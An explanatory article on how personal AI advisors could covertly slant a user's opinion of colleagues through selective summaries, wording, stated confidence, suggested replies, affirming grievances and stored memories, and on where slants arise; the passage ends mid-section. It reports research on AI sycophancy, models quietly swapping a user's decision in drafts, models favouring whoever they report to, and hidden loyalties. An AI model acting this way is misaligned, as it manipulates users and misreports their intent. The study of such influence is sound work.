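# Could a personal AI advisor covertly shape what its user thinks of other people, and how could this be detected?

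## What is a personal AI advisor, and what counts as covert influence?

A personal AI advisor is an AI assistant that one person uses over months, with memory of past conversations and access to some of that person's messages, contacts or calendar. People use such assistants to catch up on a long email thread, find the restaurant a friend mentioned, or word a difficult reply. Much of this work concerns other people, so the assistant's output can affect the user's social judgements, which are the user's views of someone else's character, motives, trustworthiness or blame in a quarrel. Covert influence occurs when the advisor shifts the user's beliefs or judgements in a direction that nobody has disclosed to the user. The scope for such influence depends partly on what the products can do, which changed considerably during 2026.

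### What current assistants see and remember

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in June, and the beta reached iPhones with iOS 27 in September. It searches the user's messages, emails and photos for what it needs to answer a question, and it can use what is on the screen. When it drafts a message, it imitates the way the user normally writes to that recipient. In Apple's example, a user who usually sends a manager short bullet points gets a draft in short bullet points. Past conversations stay in a Siri app, and iCloud syncs them across the user's devices.

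ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Since late October, users have also been able to connect their iCloud mail and calendar, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In September, OpenAI added "dots", always-on assistants that keep working between conversations, and in early December it opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that learn what matters to the user and look for ways to help before anyone asks. They also learn about the people around the user. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, gave reporters the example of a dot that had learned his wife's preference for matcha and the kinds of playground that suit his son, according to Digiday's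 *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. Users can text a dot, but this doesn't give it access to their other text conversations.

Google's equivalent is Personal Intelligence, which connects its Gemini assistant to Gmail, Calendar, Photos and other services. Google tells users that it can personalise answers with insights about "you, your relationships, and people in your world". In November, Google made Gemini's task mode free in six countries. According to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, it can connect to more than 60 apps. The French technology site Clubic described one routine use in *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous à votre place*, in which Gemini goes through email and calendar each morning and picks out what deserves attention.

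### Maya and Tom

Maya, an invented user, shares a project with a colleague called Tom. Tom writes to her many times a day, by email and in the team's chat, and she no longer reads all of it. Her AI advisor summarises Tom's messages each morning, drafts her replies to him, and answers her questions about him, such as whether he will finish on time or whether he meant a remark as a dig. In a few months, her manager will ask whether she wants Tom on the next project.

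Suppose Tom writes on Monday that the client figures will be late because finance has not released them. He apologises and offers to finish them on Thursday evening. The advisor could condense this to "Tom is late with the figures again", or to "Tom is waiting for finance and expects to finish on Thursday". If Tom has been late before, both sentences are true, but Maya would probably form different opinions of him from them. If she reads a hundred such summaries before her manager asks, the advisor's choice of style might matter.

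### On the phone or on the provider's servers

An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, while a server-based model runs in a data centre that the provider controls. Siri AI uses both. The index that finds Tom's messages works entirely on the phone. According to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, most processing of personal data also happens there. Requests that are too complex for the phone go to Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute. Dots and Gemini's task mode run in the cloud. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and Google gives each account an isolated virtual machine.

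This changes who holds the records. If Maya uses ChatGPT, her conversations and memories sit with OpenAI, and she sees only part of what shaped an answer. Her memory summary is high-level and can omit details, and the list of sources beneath a reply "may not show every factor". She also cannot fully clear the record whenever she wants. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that the owner of a dot cannot delete individual memories, only the whole dot. Records on a company's servers are useful to someone who later investigates a complaint, provided the company grants access.

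Apple's design has nearly the opposite consequence. Private Cloud Compute does not store personal data or make it available to Apple. This is good for Maya's privacy, but it also means Apple should have no server log of what Siri told her about Tom. Maya has the evidence instead, in her conversation history and in a report of requests sent to the servers, which she can export from her phone's settings.

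Where the model runs also affects who can examine it. Anybody with an account can carry out a black-box audit, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's internals or its training data. If the model runs on a server, only the provider and those it gives access can carry out a white-box audit. Having the model on Maya's phone helps an auditor only if the maker has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or left them readable.

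A privacy guarantee does not guarantee fairness. Apple invites outside experts to verify its promise about personal data, and SlashGear reports a bounty of up to $1 million. Those experts check where the data goes. An advisor that never sends data off the phone could pass that check and still have a slant, which is a consistent tilt in its output for or against a person, group or option, whether or not anyone intended it.

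An advisor's model can also change without the user installing anything. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users in the chat tab, and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, followed a day later for the Free and Go plans. A test of Maya's advisor in September would therefore reveal little about the advisor she had by mid-October, although the newer one could still draw on her chats and memories. An on-device model stays the same until the device installs a new one, so a tester can hold the version fixed, but the maker still decides what the next version contains.

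### Measuring influence against a neutral baseline

The definition of covert influence rests on a comparison with something that did not happen. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same kind of comparison: an AI system influences people when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. For an advisor, the relevant comparison is with the neutral baseline, the advice or belief that would have resulted from an advisor without the slant. In symbols, if *B* is what Maya believes after using her advisor and *B₀* is what she would have believed with the neutral one, then

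influence = *B* − *B₀*.

The effect of an advisor's slant differs from a belief shift, which is the measured difference between a person's stated belief before and after using an AI system. Suppose Maya rates Tom's reliability at 70 out of 100 in January and 55 in March, a belief shift of 15 points. Tom missed some deadlines, and a neutral advisor would have brought her rating down to 60, so the slant accounts for only 5 of those points. A slant can also have an effect without any belief shift. If Tom had an excellent winter and a neutral advisor would have raised Maya's rating to 80, but she still rates him at 70 in March, the slant has left her rating 10 points lower than it would have been.

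Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare them across different scales. If people's ratings of a colleague have an SD of 20 points, a 5-point change is a quarter of an SD.

Nobody can observe *B₀* for Maya herself, because there is only one of her. An experiment can instead randomly assign people to a slanted or a neutral advisor and compare the two groups' averages. Gausen calls such trials the gold standard for measuring effects on people, but also stresses that influence depends on the user, the length of use and the context. The average effect in one experiment may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect on Maya.

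The experimenter must also decide what the neutral advisor outputs, which is hard because every summary leaves something out. Some information is lost before the model starts writing. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of its system, explains that Gemini 3 could take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, while a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant, which Google calls "context packing". Every setting loses some information, and some of Tom's messages will be left out on any given day.

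Several baselines are possible, and each has a flaw. One is Maya reading Tom's messages herself, without an advisor. But she skims, and she may remember the irritating messages best, so an advisor that corrected her unfairness would count as influencing her. (This fits the definition, since covert influence need not be harmful.) Another baseline is the same product with personalisation off. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option, and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat. Maya can use these to make a rough comparison herself, which can show whether her history is affecting the answers. However, any slant in the underlying model remains in both versions, and the unpersonalised one has no information about Tom unless she pastes in his messages.

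A third approach is the paired test, which gives an advisor two inputs that differ in one respect, such as who sent a message, and compares the outputs. If the advisor summarizes Monday's message as "late again" under Tom's name and "waiting for finance" under another colleague's, the tester has found a difference without deciding what the perfect summary would be. The test cannot detect a bias that affects everyone equally, such as a habit of describing all colleagues with suspicion.

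It seems best to treat neutrality as relative to a baseline, so anyone who claims that an advisor has influenced somebody should state which baseline they are using. A slant that recurs across many summaries is much stronger evidence of influence than one summary that leaves out an apology.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Some influence on Maya's opinion of Tom is legitimate. If she asks whether to rely on him and the advisor lists four missed deadlines with dates, she may rightly change her mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, adapts an older philosophical distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, and research on generative AI usually follows its version. Both are outputs likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or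 behaviour. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a simpler distinction: persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. Maya can check a list of dates against the messages, see whether Tom was late, and decide that two of the four delays were her own fault.

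El-Sayed and colleagues separate outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from how the person was influenced. Rational persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome. In their example, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm even when the outcome is fine, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy.

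The paper also concedes that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since many conversations mix the two. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. An advisor that summarises messages raises a slightly different problem. "Tom is late with the figures again" is true, and Maya can check it, but she can't check the apology that the summary left out because she doesn't know it exists. She could open the original message, but the point of having the advisor is that she doesn't have to. The closest fit in El-Sayed and colleagues' list of features that can contribute to persuasion is probably cherry-picking, which they place under altering the environment in which someone chooses.

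Covert influence and manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same. An advisor that warned Maya that everybody would blame her if she trusted Tom would be playing on her fears openly. An advisor that dropped the apologies from Tom's messages might never write a false or emotive sentence, but its influence would still be covert. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Many accounts treat covertness as important, but El-Sayed and colleagues cite Klenk, who argues that there are counterexamples, and their own definition doesn't require it. Whether influence is covert depends more narrowly on whether Maya knows which way the advisor leans. She would know if she had asked for the case against Tom, but a general notice that AI can make mistakes would not tell her.

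### Intended and unintended influence

Under this definition, covert influence need not be intended. Venkatachary lists faults that Google was working to fix in early 2026, and several could distort a social judgement by accident. The model sometimes mixed up people, for instance by attributing a brother's taste in music to the user who had bought him concert tickets. It could label a sibling as a friend or miss a divorce, and it sometimes overlooked a correction the user had already made. An advisor with faults like these might keep attributing another colleague's complaint to Tom even after Maya had corrected it. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and affirm its user, is a less random source of distortion. If Maya grumbles about Tom, the advisor may take her side and then base its later answers on that view.

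Influence is intended when somebody has arranged for it. The advisor then has a hidden aim, which is an objective the user does not know about. Training can also produce a hidden aim that no one chose, so the distinction between intended and unintended influence is not entirely clear. A secret loyalty is a hidden aim of serving a particular person or organisation, such as a rival of Tom's or the company that supplies the advisor.

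Maya could receive the same sentence, "Tom is late with the figures again", in all of these cases, and she couldn't tell from it which case she was in. The difference matters more to people who can examine how the advisor was set up and trained, because a deliberate slant may have left an instruction or a set of training examples for an investigator to find. An accidental slant may leave no such trace, and the only evidence may be the pattern in the summaries.

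## How could an advisor change what its user thinks of someone?

An advisor can affect Maya's view of Tom at every stage between his message and her reply. It selects which of his messages she sees, condenses them, and describes what he did in its own words. When she asks about him, it answers with more or less confidence. It also drafts her replies, responds to her complaints, and stores notes that it uses in later advice. It can influence her in almost all of these ways without saying anything false, so someone who checked every sentence against Tom's messages might find no errors and still miss a slant.

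Researchers have studied some of these mechanisms much more than others. Most of the experiments are about public issues such as the death penalty, and the few about people mostly use strangers or invented characters.

### Choosing which messages to surface

Suppose Tom sends Maya twelve messages on Tuesday, and her AI advisor picks three for her morning summary. Two of the twelve are complaints about a meeting, one thanks her for covering for him, one asks for more time, and the rest are routine. If the advisor picks the complaints and the request, Maya will think worse of Tom than if she had read all twelve, even though the summary contains nothing false. This can happen without anyone designing the advisor to make Tom look bad, because an advisor that ranks messages by urgency will probably put problems ahead of thanks.

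The nearest evidence comes from social media feeds and search engines. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) changed how many hostile political posts people saw in their feeds. People who saw fewer ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Such degrees usually come from a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. The paper compares each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. However, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79, so the true effects could be close to zero.

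*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports a larger change from slanted search results. In one experiment, participants searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who took the view that their results favoured rose from 135 to 159, or by 17.8%. On an 11-point scale, the two groups with slanted results moved about one point towards the favoured view, while the control group barely moved.

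Neither experiment involved anyone the participants knew. Unlike someone reading a political feed, Maya can also check her impression of Tom against his other messages, which are still in her inbox.

### Summarising

When an advisor summarizes a message, it also selects which parts to include, and it replaces the sender's words with its own. If Tom apologizes for being late with the figures again, the advisor can write "Tom is late with the figures again", which is true but leaves out the apology.

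*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of loss changes the tone of a text. The researchers had four language models, all small or old by current standards, summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. For the reviews, the two labels differed in 14.5% to 16% of cases with three of the models and in 34.5% with the fourth. For the interviews, they differed in 22% to 26% of cases across the four models.

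Most of these changes were modest. No more than 2.2% of any model's summaries turned a negative text positive, and even fewer turned a positive text negative. In the reviews the models mostly toned down praise, but in the interviews they toned down criticism somewhat more often than they added it, so they did not generally make things sound worse. Some of the differences are probably labelling errors on borderline texts.

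A sentence's position in the source also mattered. Alessa and colleagues split each text into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each part, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between 4% and 7.6% of summaries were top-heavy, meaning that their similarity to the beginning exceeded their similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. If Maya's advisor has the same tendency, a colleague who opens with an apology would come across better than Tom, who gives the bad news first and apologises at the end.

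A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers five families of models and gives higher averages, 26.42% for changes of tone and 10.12% for top-heavy summaries. It also includes a test in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. However, MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as negative reviews that came out positive. The result therefore shows the effect that badly distorted summaries can have, rather than the effect of typical ones.

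*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) provides better evidence about typical summaries. The researchers recruited 1,912 people who roughly matched US demographics. Each person read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one set of GPT-4o summaries, the researchers gave the model no political instruction and told it only to act as a historian and teacher. The other two sets had a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

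Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The averages were:

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

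An accurate summary that nobody had tried to slant still moved opinion slightly. This finding is fragile, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues looked at each group separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect. The evidence for deliberate framing is firmer, since the deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. Wikipedia, the baseline for these comparisons, may also be slanted.

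AI summaries can also treat people differently depending on their ethnicity. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind Apple's on-device summaries on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White and over 80% of the time when the person was Hispanic or Asian. The testers reached the model through Apple's interface for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The February test predates the current Siri AI and examined only the summaries, not their effect on readers.

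Some summaries in that test did contain false statements. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. If nobody in a team chat says who lost a file, a similar error could produce a summary in which Tom lost it.

### Wording and tone

An advisor can keep all the facts and still change how they sound. "Tom asked about the budget again" and "Tom kept pressing about the budget" describe the same email. Neither is false, but a more heavily loaded word can make a statement false, as when "Tom hasn't answered yet" becomes "Tom refused to answer".

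In one experiment in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI-written descriptions had a very large effect on the traits people chose for male and female characters. Participants chose the traits first alone and then with an AI recommender. The recommendations came with short character descriptions, written by GPT-3.5, that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or stayed neutral. Participants' choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions reinforced stereotypes and less so when they challenged them. However, the participants probably had little else to go on, whereas Maya has worked with Tom for months.

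Maya also asks her advisor about Tom's tone, such as whether he meant a remark as a dig. To slant its answer, the advisor may have to say something false, or at least skew its reading of the remark. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* describes a prototype that showed viewers an AI's estimates of the emotions of people in videos. The researchers had made these estimates more positive or more negative than usual, and viewers' impressions of those people's emotions, words and actions shifted in the same direction.

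*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured how often people give way on such questions. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer on 32.72% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed. They therefore kept their answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, even though they had no personal knowledge of the faces. Maya knows Tom's sense of humour, so she might give way less often, but a short written remark can be harder to interpret than a face.

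### Stated confidence

An advisor could sway its user by overstating its confidence. From the same evidence, it could say "Tom may miss Thursday's deadline" or "Tom will miss Thursday's deadline." The second might turn out to be true, but if the advisor has no good grounds for certainty, it misrepresents how much anyone knows. Overstating confidence therefore comes closer to requiring a falsehood than selecting facts or choosing wording does.

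In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues varied both the confidence and the detail of AI responses. Their 304 American participants rated each factual claim or opinion from 0 to 100, read an AI response to it, and then rated the claim or opinion again. The responses came in six versions, which combined two levels of detail with three tones. They had either little detail (one source and one key fact) or a lot (at least two of each, plus statistics). Their tone was hesitant (with words like "might"), emphatic (with words like "undoubtedly") or plain (with neither).

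The researchers measured movement towards the AI's position as

belief shift = *a* × (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ₚ are the ratings before and after the response, and *a* is +1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. If someone rated a claim at 60, read a response against it and moved to 45, the shift would be +15.

Plain responses moved people most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hesitant ones. In the researchers' statistical model, extra detail added nearly 4 points. High detail and a plain tone each more than doubled the odds that somebody would switch sides, but an emphatic tone had no detectable effect on switching. Wu and colleagues noticed that their AI model used the plain tone by default. An advisor would therefore not have to sound pushy to persuade its user about Tom, and a calm paragraph with details such as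 dates and percentages would probably work better.

Every AI answer in the factual part of the experiment was correct, so these changes did not depend on false information. No group rated the claims twice without seeing an AI response, so some of the change could come from being asked again. The differences between the versions are more reliable. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread that position.

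The influence in this experiment was open, because participants could see which side the AI took and knew it was responding to their claim. Maya's advisor would be influencing her covertly if it consistently used the plain tone for Tom's failures and the hesitant one for his successes.

### Suggested replies

When Tom asks for another day, Maya might start typing "Thanks for letting me know" and see her advisor suggest "but I need to be able to rely on these dates". The suggestion expresses an attitude but makes no claim about Tom that could be false. If she accepts it, that attitude becomes part of her own message.

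Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested how such suggestions affect people's opinions in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

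On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so new information cannot fully explain the result. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text. Seeing the suggestions therefore seems to be enough to shift some people's views, though these users chose not to accept the text and may differ from the others in other ways.

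In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, except in the control group.

About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in opinion. This is worrying for Maya, because a warning is the simplest protection a company could offer. The researchers measured opinions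 only in the short term, so they do not know whether the change lasted.

Why the suggestions worked is also unclear, but Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They might infer their opinions from their own writing, as Maya might conclude from her curt reply that she is annoyed with Tom. Or the suggestions might bring one side's arguments to mind. If the last explanation is right, reading a suggested reply would influence Maya even if she deleted it.

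*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote about job candidates, a task closer to messaging a colleague than writing an essay on fracking is. The 672 participants read the résumés of two invented applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, whose qualifications matched. They then wrote about 150 words on each from memory, with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions for John were always neutral. Those for Jennifer emphasised competence ("confident in financial analysis"), warmth ("friendly and approachable") or neither, and the negative suggestions followed the same pattern.

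Suggestions about competence made participants rate Jennifer as more competent and choose her more often to lead a difficult project, but also made them less keen to work with her. The suggestions closed the gap between the salaries participants proposed for her and for John, a gap that was present in the other two groups. Hiring choices did not change significantly, and John remained the favourite in every group. Participants were mostly unaware that the suggestions were meant to change how they saw Jennifer, and several praised the assistant as helpful.

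This is direct evidence that wording suggestions can change how someone judges an individual, in a setting much like Maya's decision about the next project. The effect of ordinary suggestions is probably smaller, because participants had to request at least eight and could see their own evaluations while they rated the candidates. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that people who saw or accepted more suggestions changed their decisions more. One might expect such a relationship if the wording affected decisions directly.

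AI help can also remove opinions. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on AI than among those who didn't use it. AI-assisted drafts might similarly make Maya sound more even-handed about Tom than she is. The experiment does not address whether they would also make her feel more even-handed.

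### Affirming a grievance

If Maya writes that Tom is impossible to work with, the advisor might reply that her frustration makes sense. It can do this without saying anything false, because her frustration is real and the advisor has heard only her side. Tom's advisor could be telling him the same thing about her. This mechanism has the most direct evidence from real relationships. In experiments, people who discussed their own quarrels with an affirming AI became more certain that they were right.

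### Stored memories

An advisor can save a user's complaint about someone and use it after the user's irritation has passed. Suppose it saves a note in January that Maya finds Tom unreliable. Tom then meets every deadline for eight weeks, and in March Maya's manager asks her about the next project. If she consults the advisor and the note shapes its answer, her irritation from January will count against Tom again. No one had to make a false statement, because the note was accurate when the advisor saved it and has since gone out of date.

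Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied whether an assistant's accumulated picture of its user can override what the user now wants. The experiments bear only indirectly on Maya's case, because none measured whether an assistant changes its user's opinion of a third person, and the history consisted of earlier turns in one conversation rather than memories that a product stores for months.

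One experiment tested six models on a dispute about an invented employee called Alex. A simulated executive and the model discussed for ten rounds whether removing Alex from the company had been right. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back after ten rounds of defending the removal. The six models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote the message in all 130 runs.

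The history therefore changed how the models treated a request about a colleague. Of the 197 messages, 71 also contained changes that the executive had not asked for. Most of these changes added apologies or conciliatory language, often in letters to Alex, so they do not show that an old grievance makes later drafts harsher. In a separate test, a simulated founder discussed taking a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision properly. Another 36 emails replaced the decision with a pause or delay, and the remaining 45 responses withheld the email.

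Yang then tested how people respond to such a replacement, using scripted replies instead of a live model. The 360 participants imagined that they had invested in a start-up, helped to write a letter promoting it, and later decided to withdraw. Sixty of them asked for a cancellation letter but received one that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change. Forty-five of the sixty (75%) sent it, and eleven of those who sent it said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, the sixty rated the assistant as no more likely to have tried to change their minds than did participants who had received the letter they asked for.

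These participants had no real money at stake, and they could not edit the letter, only approve it, ask for changes or hold it back. Many may also have had second thoughts, since 43% of the people who received the correct letter ended up preferring suspension too. Still, the result suggests that users may not treat a draft as an attempt to persuade them, even when it changes their decision. Maya might send a lukewarm recommendation for Tom even if she had asked for a warm one.

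### From public issues to people the user knows

The experiments here connect only one of these mechanisms, affirming a grievance, to judgements of real acquaintances. The tests of biased autocomplete, default summaries and stated confidence used public issues, historical events and general claims. The search experiment also used a public issue, and the feed experiment measured feelings towards a political party. Jennifer, John and Alex are invented, and the experiments on faces and emotions used people the participants had no relationship with.

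It is hard to know how well these results carry over to Maya's opinion of Tom. The effect might be weaker because she has her own experience of him, and Wu and colleagues found that people with stronger initial beliefs changed their views less. She can also ask Tom what he meant, while people reading about the Seattle General Strike can't ask its participants. But the effect might be stronger because newspapers and opponents can correct a slanted account of a public issue, whereas Maya may be the only person who sees the advisor's account of Tom's emails.

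An advisor's influence seems likely to depend on how well the user knows the person. It would probably affect her opinion of Tom, whom she works with every day, less than her opinion of a new client whose emails she knows only from the advisor's summaries.

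## Where could a slant come from?

A slant can arise from a model's ordinary training without anybody wanting it. An advertiser, the company that runs the assistant, or an outsider who gets text into its memory can also introduce one for their own gain. These routes require very different amounts of access. Very few people can tamper with the training of a model that a billion people use, but anyone with Maya's email address can send her a message that her advisor will read.

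### Leanings from training

A model learns first from human text, then from example answers and ratings, and it can pick up a slant at either stage. The ethnic differences that AI Forensics found in Apple's summaries probably arose this way. This kind of slant can arise without anyone having special access, and anyone who benefits from it does so by luck. If Tom writes bluntly, or in his second language, Maya's advisor might describe him less kindly than a colleague who writes more smoothly.

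A leaning can also depend on whom the assistant works for. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models to recommend how much an invented firm should spend on research or marketing. The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Cuts would raise income at once but could cost the firm later. In half the runs the firm was about to narrowly clear the target, and in the other half it was about to miss by $30,000. Each model learned from two sentences whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every model also had instructions to be objective.

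When the bonus was in danger, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget. Those reporting to the auditor cut an extra 4.3%, which may be a reasonable response to a shortfall. The effect of working for the person with the bonus is therefore the difference between the two:

8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 percentage points.

That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though the comparison with the board and auditor combined (4.2 points) meets it. In a more persuasive follow-up with four models, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 12.2% when the bonus was the chief executive's and only 4.2% when it was another executive's. Three of the eight models in the main test showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus, and most of the eight were small or fairly old.

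The study by So and Imas tested budgets rather than opinions of people, but its result is relevant if Maya's employer supplies her advisor and tells it that it reports to her manager. The advisor might then favour the manager's interests when Maya asks about Tom, without being told to.

### Rewards for approval and longer use

Companies also adjust models using feedback from users. People tend to rate an agreeable answer above an unwelcome one, so training on their ratings can produce sycophancy. The company gains a more popular product and needs only the access it already has. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

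This kind of slant would follow Maya's mood. The advisor would judge Tom more harshly when she was annoyed with him and more kindly when she was pleased with him, so its answers might show no slant against him when averaged over a year.

Rewarding longer use could instead lead an advisor to dwell on conflicts. A company that sells advertising can show more ads to people who chat longer, and an advisor that kept returning to Maya's quarrel with Tom would probably hold her attention longer than one that suggested phoning him. This argument is based on incentives, not an observed case.

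### Advertising

An advertiser would benefit if an advisor quietly preferred its products, but it would need the provider's cooperation. Providers already do business with advertisers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* traces advertising in AI assistants from Perplexity's experiments in 2024 to Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that the ad business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in September.

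OpenAI's main promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI labels ads as sponsored and places them apart from the answer. It matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the chats. Ads cannot appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

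Some of the separation between ads and answers in ChatGPT has become harder to see. The first ads sat in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label. By October the box was gone and the label was off to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI told AdExchanger that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. OpenAI also sells sponsored "business agents", which let users chat with a company's own assistant inside ChatGPT. It extended them beyond the United States in November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

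A fainter label is not evidence that advertisers have changed any answers. Schneier on Security mentions users who suspect paid placements in ChatGPT's responses, but calls this speculation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes pilots in which two verification firms check that ads stay away from unsuitable conversations. These checks protect advertisers' reputations but don't test whether the answers are independent of advertisers.

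Most advertisers don't care what Maya thinks of Tom. Advertising could affect a social judgement mainly when the person being judged is also selling something, such as when Maya is choosing between a freelance designer she knows and an agency that advertises. Paying subscribers currently see no ads in ChatGPT, although OpenAI has not ruled out ads in dots, as Digiday reported.

### Instructions from the company that runs the assistant

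The company that runs an assistant usually gives it standing instructions that users do not see. Changing these instructions is much easier than retraining the model. A business that has built its product on someone else's model, such as a travel site or Maya's employer, can also change them.

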